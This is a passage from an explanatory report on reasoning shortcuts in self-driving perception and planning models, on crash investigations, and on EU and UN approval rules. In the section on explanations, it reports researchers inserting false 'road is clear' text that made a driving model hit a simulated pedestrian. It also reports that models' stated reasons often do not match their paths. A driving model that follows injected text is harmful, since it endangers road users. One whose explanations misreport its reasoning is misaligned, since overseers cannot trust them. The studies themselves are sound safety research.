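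All five models scored lower, by 18 points for DeepProbLog, 10 for the logic tensor network, 15 for the concept bottleneck model, 46 for the ordinary network and 9 for the one with CLIP features. The first two results are the most relevant to reasoning shortcuts, because these models have a written rule layer that an engineer can replace without retraining the extractor. If the new rules are correct, the additional errors must come from the concepts or from differences between the test scenes.

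The concept scores do not predict which models did best in the ambulance test. The concept bottleneck model had the best concepts but the lowest test score, while the network with CLIP features had the worst concepts and the highest test score. This may be because neither model has written rules to replace, so the test measures something different for them. The noisy method of finding concepts in the CLIP network may also have made its concepts look worse than they were.

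A more convincing experiment would compare two copies of DeepProbLog that differ only in whether they had concept supervision. If only the unsupervised copy's score fell under the ambulance rules, wrong concepts would be the obvious explanation. The five-model comparison does not include such a pair. The test also averages over four actions, so an 18-point drop does not show how often the simulated ambulance would have driven towards a person.

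### Vision-language models

*Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* (Chen, Vergari and Zhao, 2026) is a more recent test of whether larger, general-purpose models avoid the problem. It covers vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. The main model was Qwen2.5-VL, with 7 billion parameters. The driving experiment used 6,820 SDD-OIA images for training, 1,464 for validation, 1,464 for an ordinary test and 1,000 for an out-of-distribution test.

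This test differs from the ambulance one. The traffic rules stay the same, but the out-of-distribution images require combinations of actions that the researchers left out of the training data. The scoring is also stricter, since an image counts as correct only if the model gets all four actions right.

The researchers compared several ways of using the vision-language model. In end-to-end fine-tuning, it learned from images and correct answers to produce the actions directly. In a system called Prism, it described the concepts and a separate language model applied the rules. In the researchers' own method, VLC, it recognised the concepts and a logical circuit applied the rules. The circuit cannot make a reasoning error if its rules are correct.

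The end-to-end model did much worse on the held-out combinations than on the ordinary test, which suggests that it had learned an incomplete or incorrect version of the rules. Prism did poorly on both, getting 15.6% of images right on the ordinary test and 17.1% on the held-out combinations. VLC did best on both tests, but only after the researchers fine-tuned its vision-language model on the concept labels.

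Before this fine-tuning, the model did not identify all 21 concepts correctly in any of the test images. Afterwards it did so in 37.3% of the ordinary test images and 31.9% of the out-of-distribution ones. These figures look low partly because one wrong concept makes the whole image count as wrong. If errors were independent, a model that was right about each concept 95% of the time would get all 21 right in only 34% of images. The circuit always derives the right actions from the right concepts, so VLC's actions are right at least as often as its full set of concepts.

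Simpler tasks in the same study show the failure of end-to-end training more clearly. In one, the model had to determine whether a row of handwritten zeros and ones contained an odd number of ones. After fine-tuning on rows of three digits, it was right 99.8% of the time on new rows of that length but only 46.6% on rows of five, which is no better than guessing. A second vision-language model, InternVL3.5, failed in almost the same way. But on a task about the shapes and colours of objects, the fine-tuned InternVL3.5 remained at least 95% accurate when the number of objects increased.

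These results support the case for separating recognition from rules, but VLC avoids reasoning shortcuts by training on concept labels, which are expensive to collect. It also needs someone to supply the right rules. When Chen and colleagues asked a 7-billion-parameter language model to translate plain-English descriptions of the SDD-OIA rules into logic, its formulas agreed with the true rules for only about half of the possible inputs.

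Qwen2.5-VL is much smaller than the leading models of late 2026, so its scores are a poor guide to what the best models can recognise. On the simpler tasks, a version with 32 billion parameters recognised concepts much better than one with 3 billion. Better recognition would help VLC directly, but it might not help a model that has to work out the rules itself, since the larger versions without fine-tuning still did no better than chance on the five-digit odd-or-even task.

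### How far the results apply to production vehicles

None of these experiments tested a production vehicle, and their scores cannot be used to estimate how many vehicles on the road have wrong concepts. The models received one frame at a time and chose among four broad actions. A production system can track a pedestrian across frames, often with several cameras or other sensors, and must control speed and steering continuously. An action score of 70 or 80 would be far too low for a vehicle on a public road.

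How a manufacturer trains its perception software matters more here than how large the software is. If people have outlined the pedestrians in the training images, the software has the concept supervision that most of these research models lacked. It may still learn other shortcuts, such as relying on the background, but training directly rewards it for distinguishing pedestrians from red lights. The experiments are more relevant to a system that learns mainly from recorded driving.

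Recorded driving contains more information than the labels "stop" and "go". Drivers tend to stop at a marked line for a red light, but they may slow down, swerve or wait for a pedestrian almost anywhere. A model trained to reproduce these differences should be more likely to distinguish red lights from pedestrians than one trained only to predict "stop". By the logic of the counting theorem, such training should rule out some shortcuts, but the experiments on BDD-OIA and SDD-OIA did not test this.

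The experiments provide evidence that good actions do not prove that a model has learned good concepts, even when it obeys written traffic rules. To find out whether a particular vehicle has this problem, an investigator would need to know what was in each test scene and what the software identified there. What the software identified is difficult to determine if the system produces only steering and speed, because it may have no "pedestrian" output to check.

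## Shortcuts in object detectors and end-to-end driving models

One objection to the experiments on reasoning shortcuts is that perception software trained on labelled pedestrians and traffic lights should not confuse the two. Researchers who study these shortcuts largely agree. Marconato and colleagues limit the problem to models trained without direct supervision of their concepts, and Chen and colleagues expect a simple combination of recognition and fixed rules to be enough when developers supervise the concepts.

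The objection is right about the swap itself, since a penalty for wrong concepts would rule out all 26 shortcuts in the two-concept example.

Labels specify the correct answer but not the evidence a detector should use to reach it, so a detector may recognise pedestrians partly by the crossing they usually stand on. End-to-end driving models, which learn to turn camera images into a planned path, may have no supervised concepts. Those that include a supervised detector can still plan from other information, in which case the labels do not help much.

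### Context in object detection

Using the surroundings often improves a detector's average accuracy, but it can also make the detector miss pedestrians in unusual places. Suppose a blurred silhouette alone gives odds of 4 to 1 that a pedestrian is present. On a striped crossing, where the training images often show people, the surroundings might triple the odds to 12 to 1, a probability of 92%. In the middle of a block, where the training images rarely show people, the surroundings might divide the odds by five, to 0.8 to 1, or 44%. A detector that reports anything above 50% would find the person on the crossing and miss the same person in the middle of the block. This could happen even if every training label were correct.

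To measure this reliance, *ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) cut objects out of everyday photographs and placed them on other natural backgrounds. Across five detectors tested on photographs with a single object, the number of missed objects rose by 90% to 227%, while false detections fell by 33% to 61%. The detectors mostly failed to report the object rather than mistaking it for something else. Missed objects increased most for Faster R-CNN, the type of detector that supplied the image features in the BDD-OIA experiments.

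These are relative increases. A detector that missed 10 objects in 100 would miss about 33 after a rise of 227%. Pasting an object onto a new background can leave visible traces, so the researchers also checked unedited photographs and found that the detectors again tended to miss objects in unusual settings. However, detection was best on moderately typical backgrounds and got worse on the most typical ones.

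The photographs were not driving images, but an older study, *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk* (Shetty, Schiele and Fritz, 2018), included roads. It tested a model that labels every pixel of an image, and scored it by the overlap between the area it marked and the true area, where 1 is a perfect match. For roads, the overlap was 0.86 in images with cars and 0.68 in images without them. For sidewalks, it was 0.67 and 0.40. Images without cars may be harder for other reasons, but erasing a single object from an image could be enough to make the model label a sidewalk where there was none. Training on such edited images made the model more robust, and Zlotnikov and colleagues also improved their detectors by varying the context during training.

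Relying on context does not always reduce accuracy much. In *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*, Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025) generated images of 82 types of German traffic sign. One training set showed each sign in its usual surroundings, such as a wildlife warning in the countryside, and another used random surroundings. The networks trained on the usual surroundings generally gave more weight to the background, but their accuracy fell by only about 0.1 percentage points on images with random backgrounds. One network's accuracy fell from 99.89% to 99.80%. This nearly doubled its error rate, but part of the increase came from the images themselves, since a network trained on random backgrounds also did slightly worse on them. Traffic signs are designed to be easy to recognise, and these were large in the image. A distant pedestrian at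 night is much harder to make out, so the surroundings may matter more to a detector.

None of these experiments tested whether a detector needs a crossing to recognise a pedestrian. The closest example is a prediction model, described in *Coupling Intent and Action for Pedestrian Crossing Behavior Prediction* (2021), that estimates whether a pedestrian is about to cross. In one scene, two people were waiting to cross where there was no crosswalk, traffic light or sign. The full model gave them a low crossing score because it did not find the infrastructure that usually goes with crossing, while a version that used only the pedestrian and the immediate surroundings gave a high one. This single case does not show how often such errors occur.

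### Copying the driver's past actions

Imitation learning trains a model to do what a human driver did in recorded traffic. A driver's action leaves traces in the images that follow, and the model can learn from these traces instead of from whatever the driver was reacting to. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) called this causal confusion. In their example, the camera's view includes the dashboard, where an indicator lights up whenever the driver brakes. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) explains that a hazard on the road makes the driver brake, which turns on the indicator, so the indicator and the braking occur together even though the indicator doesn't cause the braking.

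A model that relies on this cue can score well on recorded data. Suppose that a recording lasts 60 seconds at 10 frames per second, and the driver brakes once for two seconds. The indicator comes on one frame after the braking starts and goes off one frame after it ends. A model that brakes exactly when the indicator is on disagrees with the driver on two frames out of 600, so it is 99.7% accurate. But one of those two frames is when the driver reacts to the hazard. When the model drives the car, the indicator comes on only after the model brakes, and the model brakes only when the indicator is on, so the car never brakes.

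De Haan and colleagues demonstrated the effect in video games by showing the previous action on the screen. Models trained by imitation played worse with this information than without it. Hiding the dashboard would solve the problem in the driving example, but a planner normally needs the car's speed, which also carries information about past braking.

An ablation in *DriveMLP* (2026) suggests that how a planner is trained matters more than the data it receives about the car's own state. The ablation compares planners with and without this data on nuPlan, a driving benchmark scored out of 100.

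| Planner | Training | Score without own state | Score with own state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Imitation | 61.25 | 54.76 |
| DriveMLP | Imitation | 54.90 | 53.64 |
| DriveMLP | Reinforcement learning | 78.79 | 90.38 |

In reinforcement learning, the planner drives in a simulator and learns from the results, so a planner that waited for its own braking would crash and earn low rewards. Trained this way, the same DriveMLP network gained more than 11 points from the information that had slightly lowered its score under imitation. This pattern is what would be expected from causal confusion, although the drop of about one point under imitation could be noise and the scores do not measure which cue each planner used.

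The developers of ChauffeurNet, an earlier system, tried another remedy: they randomly withheld the car's past motion during training so that the model could not depend on it. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025), which mentions ChauffeurNet, calls causal confusion a persistent challenge.

### Planning from the car's own speed

A planner can also do well in tests while making little use of its cameras. The evidence comes mainly from open-loop tests, in which the model plans a path for each moment of a recorded drive and researchers compare that path with the one the human driver took. Because the drive is recorded, the model's plans don't affect what happens next.

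Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, tested a planner called VAD on nuScenes, a widely used collection of recorded drives. They changed the camera images and the car's reported speed separately. The table shows the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's path over the next three seconds, and an object detection score.

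| Input to VAD | Distance from the human path | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Normal images and speed | 0.37 m | 45.5 |
| Blank images, normal speed | 0.46 m | 0 |
| Normal images, speed halved | 3.19 m | 45.5 |
| Normal images, no own-motion data in the planning module | 0.72 m | 46.0 |

With blank images, VAD could not detect anything, but its planned path was on average only 9 centimetres further from the human driver's. It did better than a version that received camera images but whose planning module did not receive the car's speed. A small network given only the car's motion and a driving command, with no camera input, planned paths that were on average 0.35 metres from the human driver's, about the same as the complete VAD.

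One reason is that the test is easy. The car is driving straight ahead in 73.9% of the nuScenes data, and a planner that continues at the current speed has an average error of only 0.83 metres. Speed is also a legitimate input, because a car cannot change its speed much in a second. Removing the cameras still raised the share of VAD's planned paths that hit another road user from 0.33% to 0.54%, and the share that crossed the edge of the road from 2.47% to 3.71%. The averages hid most of this difference because straight roads dominate them.

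Later models with language components have the same tendency. In *OpenDriveVLA* (2025), a model given its current motion, its history and a command, but no images, had an average error of 0.77 metres. With images but without the current motion, the error was 1.34 metres. In *Speed in the Blind Spot* (2026), researchers gave vision-language models a value for the car's speed and asked them to classify the speed. Correct values helped every model. With wrong values, the models did worse than random guessing because they followed the number without reliably checking it against the images.

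### Seeing an obstacle without braking for it

A planner that ignores blank images might still respond to an obstacle in front of the car. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Alpamayo-1.5, an NVIDIA driving model that writes a short explanation and then plans a path for the next 6.4 seconds. The study used pairs of simulated scenes that were identical except for a stationary obstacle in the car's lane. In the scenes with the obstacle, 58.1% of the planned paths went through it.

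This happened even though the model had registered the obstacle. A simple classifier using the model's internal image data could detect whether an obstacle was present, with a score of 0.998, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. When the obstacle was 8 metres away, most of the planned paths did include braking, but too late.

A model can correct a wrong plan with its next one, so Cercola and colleagues also let the model replan as it drove through reconstructions of real streets. In 24 scenes, a car ahead stopped and the model had to brake to avoid it. In 13 of them, the model slowed down a little but still hit the stopped car. It had no collisions when the car ahead kept driving.

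To test what the plan depended on, the researchers removed one input at a time on real recordings. Removing the car's motion history changed the planned driving distance about ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. Without retraining the model, they then gave it the obstacle's exact position and steered the planning process towards stopping short of it. Collisions in the 24 scenes fell from 13 to zero. The model could therefore produce a suitable braking path, but the information about the obstacle had too little influence on the path it chose.

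This is the reverse of a reasoning shortcut, because Alpamayo-1.5 had the right information but produced the wrong action. A test that checked only whether the model had registered the obstacle would have missed the fault.

All the hazards in the study were simulated, so its collision rates do not apply to real roads. A classifier's ability to read information from a network also does not prove that the network uses it. The comparison between scenes with and without an obstacle is stronger evidence, because the scenes were otherwise identical. Recorded driving rarely shows a car close to a stationary obstacle at speed, because human drivers usually brake long before that point. nuScenes contains only a few such frames, so a model could have this fault and still score well on average.

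### Explanations that do not match the driving

Models such as Alpamayo-1.5 write down why they are about to stop or turn. These written reasons can help researchers find a shortcut only if they affect the driving. Researchers can test this by replacing the text and keeping everything else the same.

*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the explanations given by ORION, a model trained on simulated driving, influence its plans. The explanations agreed well with the model's actions, but their text influenced the plan through something other than its meaning. When an explanation that had accompanied braking was inserted throughout a drive on an empty road, it shortened the planned distance over three seconds by an average of 0.44 metres. The same words shuffled into nonsense shortened it by 0.43 metres, and the single word "depicts", repeated, shortened it by 0.85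 metres.

ORION's explanations were also unreliable descriptions of what was on the road. When the car was within 10 metres of a red light and the model mentioned the light at all, it gave the right colour only 54% of the time.

Alpamayo-1.5 behaved differently in the same study. Text about a pedestrian or a car made it slow down on an empty road, and text telling it to accelerate made it plan to go further. Nguyen and colleagues also placed a pedestrian near the curb, where the model normally stopped every time, and inserted a false statement that the road was clear. The car hit the pedestrian in all four trials, and in three of four when the pedestrian was in the middle of the lane. The same text had no effect when a stopped car blocked the lane.

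Cercola and colleagues found much less influence. When they turned a stopped vehicle sideways, the share of explanations that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 metres, and in the wrong direction. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) found an intermediate result in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. Changing the decision in the text moved Alpamayo-1.5's path 14% to 19% as much as blanking its cameras did.

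These findings conflict less than they seem to. Nguyen and colleagues mostly measured whether the text had any effect, and they used empty simulated roads unlike the model's training data. They regard their figures as upper bounds because the unfamiliar images probably gave the text more influence than usual. The other two groups compared the text with other inputs. Together, the results suggest that Alpamayo-1.5's explanations have a modest effect, smaller than that of the cameras and much smaller than that of the car's past motion.

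Manalu and colleagues also checked whether unedited explanations matched the accompanying paths. When Alpamayo-1.5's explanation described a move to the left or right, the path ended on that side in only 71 of 155 cases, no better than chance. AutoVLA's path matched its explanation in 187 of 202 cases on a different dataset. Some of Alpamayo's mismatches may be harmless, because a small move to the left on a road that bends right could still end on the right. But AutoVLA's higher match rate does not prove that its explanations cause its actions. Like ORION, it reacted more to missing or meaningless text than to most changes in the stated decision.

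When the researchers erased an object that a model had mentioned, its new explanation no longer mentioned the object, but the planned path sometimes did not follow that explanation. An engineer could therefore read an accurate description of the road and still not know why the car was about to turn.

### Crashes, investigations and recalls

In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. This could suggest that the detector relied on crosswalks to recognise pedestrians, but the failure alone does not establish that it had learned such a shortcut.

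In its 2019 report on the crash, the US National Transportation Safety Board explained that Uber's designers had not provided for jaywalking pedestrians. The software did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road unless they were near a crosswalk. It also kept changing its classification of Herzberg between vehicle, bicycle and "other", and discarded her earlier movements each time, which made it harder to predict that she would enter the car's path. The crosswalk rule and the discarding of earlier movements were design decisions that investigators could find by examining the software's design. A learned shortcut may have contributed to the unstable classification, but the report does not establish one. The board found that the probable cause of the crash was the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone.

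Mistakes in more recent cases resemble the examples in the research. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Tesla vehicles with Full Self-Driving, a system that requires driver supervision. Some reports described cars that drove through red lights, and others described cars that did not show the correct state of the light on their screens. The display could help identify the cause. A car that shows green at a red light has probably misread it, while a car that shows red and drives on may have a planning fault. An outside observer cannot be certain, because the software that draws the display may not be the software that chooses the action.

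The agency also opened an investigation in October 2025 into Waymo robotaxis that had passed stopped school buses, and Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles that December to update their software. A robotaxi might pass a bus in the same way because it has not recognised the flashing lights, because it has learned to treat the bus as an ordinary stopped vehicle, or because its rules for passing are wrong.

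The public documents that opened the two investigations, and Waymo's recall, concern what the vehicles did. They do not identify a learned shortcut as the cause or contain enough information to rule one out. To determine whether a shortcut was involved, investigators would need the vehicle's internal records, and preferably a way to replay the scene with one feature changed, as Cercola and colleagues did with their obstacle. A successful software update would not show whether a shortcut was the cause, because more training on school buses could correct the behaviour without revealing which cue the software had used before.

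## How automated vehicles are approved

After a crash, investigators have to reconstruct what the vehicle's software recognised. An approval authority can look earlier, because the manufacturer must submit documents and test results before selling the vehicle. What the authority examines at each step determines whether it would notice that the software reports pedestrians as red lights.

### Which rules are in force

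On 24 June 2026, the UN forum on vehicle standards voted on two versions of the same technical rules. One belongs to the 1958 agreement on type approval and the other to a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States, Canada and China.

The 1958 version, UN Regulation No. 185, is still a draft as of early December 2026. It will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the parties object by the end of January 2027, six months after the United Nations notification of 30 July. It would enter into force on the day of its adoption, except in countries that had objected or given notice that they would not apply it yet. *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report in The Korea Herald, puts the number of parties at 62, so 13 objections would block the regulation. That seems unlikely, because more than half of the parties took part in the June vote, which was unanimous.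 Until the regulation enters into force, no authority can grant an approval under it.

The version under the 1998 Agreement, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, has been formally established. Twelve members, including the European Union, China, Japan and the United States, approved it by consensus, while Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained, according to the session report in *ADS* (2026), a page on the vehicle-rule tracking website GlobalAutoRegs. But Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that each country decides separately whether and how to write the regulation into its own law, and that there is no mutual recognition of approvals.

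The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the European Union's own approval rules for fully automated vehicles. It covers three uses: carrying people or goods within a predefined area, driving a predefined route between two fixed points, and automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself and later returns to its user. The UN rules also cover systems that drive themselves in some situations, such as on a motorway, but need a person to take over in others.

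So far the EU has approved such vehicles through a small-series scheme, which exempts them from some of the usual requirements but limits each type to 1,500 registrations a year across the EU. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lifts this limit first for valet parking. The Commission reasoned that manufacturers already had systems ready for large-scale production and that UN rules on steering and braking now accommodated them. In return, it added technical requirements and tests for valet parking. The limit still applies to driverless shuttles and robotaxis.

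### The steps of an approval

The EU and UN procedures both combine a review of documents, an audit of the company, tests and monitoring after sale. The table gives the steps in order. The authority can delegate most of its work to a technical service, a testing organisation that acts on its behalf.

| Step | Who acts | What changes hands | How the authority examines perception |
|---|---|---|---|
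| Application | Manufacturer | Description of the system, its ODD and its safety concept | On paper |
| Audit of safety management | Authority or technical service | Records of the company's processes | Through the way the company develops it |
| Safety case | Manufacturer writes, authority reviews | Claims, arguments and evidence | As far as the manufacturer's evidence covers it |
| Assessment of test environments | Authority or technical service | The manufacturer's test results, and evidence that its simulators, tracks and routes suit the tests | Indirectly, through the quality of the tests |
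| Confirmatory tests | Authority or technical service | Results of the authority's own tests | Through the vehicle's behaviour |
| Approval | Authority | Certificate | No new examination |
| Monitoring in service | Manufacturer | Incident reports and recorded data | Through incidents |

The UN rules set few fixed tests. Japan's representative explained when presenting the drafts in March 2026 that they depend more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria (as reported in GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). Approval therefore depends a good deal on how an authority interprets the documents. To help authorities interpret them consistently, the working party behind the rules submitted a guidance document to the forum's November 2026 session. It covers the evidence for each requirement, the structure of the safety case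 and the choice of test environments, according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary (2026). Under a May draft, also on GlobalAutoRegs, the guidance adds no new obligations.

### What the manufacturer submits

An application in the EU starts with an information document. The European Commission's template for it has entries for the ODD, the sensors and their positions on the vehicle, the maps, the control units and an outline of the software architecture, such as a block diagram. The manufacturer also has to describe how it chose its test scenarios, which tools it used, what the results were and how uncertain they are.

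This template includes perception under "object and event detection and response", which covers everything from noticing an object to braking for it. The manufacturer reports on this under both basic performance and validation. The template has no separate entry for the images used to train the perception software or for how often the software recognises pedestrians correctly. A manufacturer could include this information in its validation results, but it could also complete every entry without it.

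The legal definition of the driving task includes the detection, recognition and classification of objects, as well as steering and braking. A car that classifies a person as a red light therefore arguably performs part of the task wrongly, even if it stops. However, the performance requirement is that the system must "detect and respond appropriately" to relevant objects and events, and stopping is the appropriate response to both a pedestrian and a red light.

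### The audit of the company

The audit examines the manufacturer's safety management system, the procedures by which the company finds hazards, makes safety decisions and checks its own work. Sidley describes the UN version as covering a vehicle's life cycle from development to use on the road, with periodic independent audits, both internal and external. In the EU, the authority or its technical service also makes spot checks to confirm that the company follows the procedures it describes.

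Carmakers often buy software from other companies, so an audit of the carmaker alone might miss the people who trained the perception model. To address this, the European Commission's 2026 amendment requires carmakers to ensure, through contracts or other arrangements, that suppliers involved in developing the system also meet most of the safety management requirements.

An auditor could learn useful things about perception, such as whether people labelled the pedestrians in the training images and whether anyone compares the model's concepts with those labels. But an audit checks that a procedure exists and that staff follow it. If the procedure only measures whether the vehicle takes the right action, staff could follow it exactly and never discover that the model has swapped two concepts.

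### The safety case

The manufacturer then has to argue that the system is safe enough. Under the UN rules, the benchmark is a competent and careful human driver, and Inside Global Tech summarises the requirement as at least matching such a driver's safety. The EU defines an unreasonable risk as one higher than that of manually driven vehicles in comparable services and situations.

The manufacturer sets its own acceptance criteria, but the European Commission suggests an indicative figure of one death per 10 million hours of operation (10⁻⁷ per hour). By Kalra and Paddock's method, a fleet would need about 30 million hours without a death to demonstrate this rate by driving alone, with 95% confidence. This would take about 2.3 years even if the manufacturer registered its full annual quota of 1,500 vehicles and drove them day and night. It also could not register them before approval. The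 safety case therefore has to combine test results with arguments about how the system works.

This step gives an authority its best opportunity to examine perception on its own. The Commission's definition of operational safety covers hazards that arise without any fault in the equipment, and gives false and missed detections as examples. When software reports a pedestrian as a red light, it misses a person and detects a light that isn't there. A thorough safety case would therefore cover how often the software makes such mistakes and what happens when it does.

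However, the manufacturer decides what evidence to offer. A thousand test runs in which the vehicle stopped would support a claim that it stops for pedestrians, however the software classified them. To support a claim that the vehicle recognises pedestrians, the manufacturer would need to compare the software's output with what was actually on the road, which would expose the swap. The UN text, as Sidley quotes it, combines the two in one requirement to "detect and respond to objects and events", so a manufacturer could reasonably offer the response as proof of the detection unless the authority asked for more.

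### Checking the tests and repeating some of them

Most of the test results come from the manufacturer, which can use simulation, test tracks and public roads. The authority must judge whether each method suits the conclusions drawn from it. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the drafters of the global technical regulation added a paragraph in June that requires the manufacturer to document what each set of simulation tools covers and where its limits are.

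The authority can also look for gaps in the manufacturer's evidence. In a proposal for the guidance document, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the engineering association SAE International suggested that assessors could point out missing situations and request further tests. Under the proposal, assessors could also vary scenarios the manufacturer had already tested, by changing the starting conditions, parameter ranges or assumptions about the environment, and compare the results with the manufacturer's or with the behaviour expected of the system.

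Confirmatory tests are the authority's own check on the safety case. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission proposed in April 2026 that the choice of scenarios should depend on the system, its ODD and the scenarios in the safety case. Under the proposal, the tests could take place inside the ODD, at its edge or outside it, and some could be virtual. The assessor could also consider the manufacturer's specific claims. If the safety case claimed that the software recognises pedestrians under street lighting, for example, the assessor could test this with night scenes, although a test of driving alone would show only whether the vehicle responded.

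Under GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), a proposal revised in August, the assessor sends the results of a failed test to the manufacturer, which repeats the test. If the manufacturer gets the same result, it must develop a remedy and provide evidence for it. If the result differs, the two sides discuss the discrepancy and agree on what to do next. This process gives the manufacturer a reason to look for the cause of a failure, but it gives neither side a reason to investigate when a vehicle passes for the wrong reason.

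### The EU's scenarios for pedestrians and traffic lights

Under the EU rules, an automated vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h on urban and rural roads must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in full view at up to 5 km/h, or a cyclist who crosses at up to 15 km/h. If something hides the person until late, the vehicle must slow by at least 20 km/h before any impact.

The European Commission also specifies when a vehicle must be able to avoid someone who moves into its lane. The measure is the time to collision, which is the time until the two would meet if neither changed speed. The vehicle has to avoid the collision if this time is longer than

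v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2

Here v is the difference in speed, β is the vehicle's maximum deceleration, ρ is the time it needs to start braking, and τ is the time it needs to reach full braking. For a vehicle whose passengers all wear seat belts, β is 6 metres per second squared, ρ is 0.1 seconds and τ is 0.3 seconds. At 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, the limit is 1.16 + 0.1 + 0.15 = 1.41 seconds, or about 19.5 metres. For a bus with standing passengers and another vehicle cutting in, the Commission assumes a lower deceleration of 2.4 metres per second squared, and the limit at the same speed rises to 3.05 seconds. The requirement applies only if the other road user was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand.

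A vehicle that takes too long to detect a person cannot meet these limits. They allow only 0.1 seconds before braking starts, and a half-second delay in detection would use up about 7 of the 19.5 metres. The limits are therefore a fairly strict test of whether the software detects something in time, but they do not depend on how it classifies the object.

Manufacturers must also derive other scenarios from the ODD. The Commission's examples include traffic lights at intersections, railway crossings and school zones, and pedestrians crossing inside and outside a marked crosswalk. Testing with pedestrians outside the crosswalk could expose a detector that relies on the crosswalk to recognise people, because testers would see the vehicle fail to brake.

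In both places, the Commission gives "yield, decelerate, stop" as its example of a correct response to a pedestrian. The vehicle must also obey the country's traffic rules, so it has to stop at a red light. The authority may test any of the performance requirements, so it can run one test with a pedestrian and no traffic light, and another with a red light and no pedestrian. A model that had swapped the two concepts would stop in both tests.

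A manufacturer may depart from the European Commission's parameters if it documents its own measures and assumptions, shows that they leave the vehicle free of unreasonable risk, and supports them with data from vehicles in service. For valet parking, the Commission states that the approval authority sets the pass criteria, based on the regulation's requirements and scenarios.

### What a pass records in a valet-parking test

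One of the new valet-parking tests uses the "smallest relevant object", the Commission's term for the smallest vulnerable road user, such as a small child, that the system can detect and react to while driving. The manufacturer specifies the object's size. Even if the manufacturer chooses a size that makes the test easy, the system must still avoid every collision with road users or obstacles in its direction of travel, and the 2022 rules call for special attention to children and prams in car parks.

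The test starts with the car driving itself through the car park. Testers place the object on its intended path, in up to eight positions. Some are in the open, at least one vehicle length from the parking space, while others are harder to see, such as just behind a curve or at the top or bottom of a ramp. The car has to stop before it reaches the object and continue once the testers remove it.

If the authority's criteria follow this description, a pass means that at each position the car stopped with the object there and drove on without it. This is better evidence than a single stop, because a car that had stopped for a shadow or a painted line on the floor would probably have stayed where it was after the testers removed the object. The comparison resembles the one Cercola and colleagues made with their simulated obstacle, and it is good evidence that the car's perception registers the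 object in some form.

A pass does not show whether the software identified the obstacle as a child, a suitcase or a concrete pillar. This may not matter for the test, since the car should stop for all three, but it could matter if the same software also controls how the car passes objects beside the path. A designer might reasonably have the car slow down more for a child, who could step out, than for a pillar. Another test places static and moving objects beside the path and requires the car to react proportionately to each. But a car could tell them apart by their movement alone, so the test might not show how it would react to a child standing still.

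The valet-parking rules also have two tests under the heading "Perception system". In one, testers cover a sensor that watches the car's path. In the other, they place objects in the path that are difficult for the car's sensors, such as ones that reflect light or barely stand out from the background. These two tests come closer to examining perception directly than the other driving tests, because the testers choose the conditions to expose known weaknesses of the sensors, but the testers still observe only whether the car reacts safely.

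### Approval and what happens afterwards

If the authority accepts the evidence, it issues a certificate. In the EU, this means the remaining risk is considered acceptable for the vehicle type to enter service, but the manufacturer stays responsible for the system's safety throughout its life.

Under the 1958 agreement, other countries that apply the same regulation recognise the approval without repeating the assessment. While the working party was drafting No. 185, Switzerland asked whether a paragraph on the powers of approval authorities would also apply to authorities that receive an approval from abroad. The British representative replied that it would apply only to the authority granting the approval, according to the session report on GlobalAutoRegs. One authority's decision about how closely to examine perception can therefore affect many countries.

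The granting authority must also check that production vehicles still match the approved type. *Compliance Evidence in the Automotive Supply Chain* (2026) notes that EU law provides for tests on samples as part of this check. Whether software matches the type depends on its version, so the EU rules require an identification number for the approved software and procedures for managing updates. An update could change what the vehicle recognises without changing any of its parts.

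Manufacturers must monitor the vehicles once they are on the road. The European Commission lists 17 kinds of event that an automated vehicle must record, including collisions, system failures, and the start and end of emergency manoeuvres. Each record contains the date, time and position, the software version and, "as appropriate", the reason for the event. Ordinary braking at a crossing is not on the list, so a car that routinely misclassifies pedestrians but still stops for them would leave no record of the error. If it braked in an emergency, the recorded reason might reveal the error, but the list of data does not specify how detailed the reason must be.

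A late change to the UN global technical regulation also made it mandatory to record images from 7 seconds before an event to 7 seconds after it, GlobalAutoRegs reports. These images would show investigators what was in front of the vehicle, but to identify a wrong concept they would also need to know what the software reported at the time. Sidley describes the recorder as storing safety-related data about the system's performance, in standard formats and with information from the manufacturer on how to interpret it. This data could include the software's concepts if the manufacturer chose to store them.

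Monitoring can also find problems before a crash. In October 2026, the European Commission presented research on safety performance indicators, which measure how safely an automated system is operating. Some record outcomes such as crashes and injuries, while others record precursors such as near misses and risky driving. The researchers tested indicators based on time and distance on SHRP2, a large collection of recorded driving that includes 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. GlobalAutoRegs reports that distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving and time to collision scored 0.832, where guessing would score 0.5. Because both indicators measure how the vehicle moves, they could reveal a perception problem that makes a car follow too closely or brake late, but not one that hasn't yet affected its driving.

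### The United States

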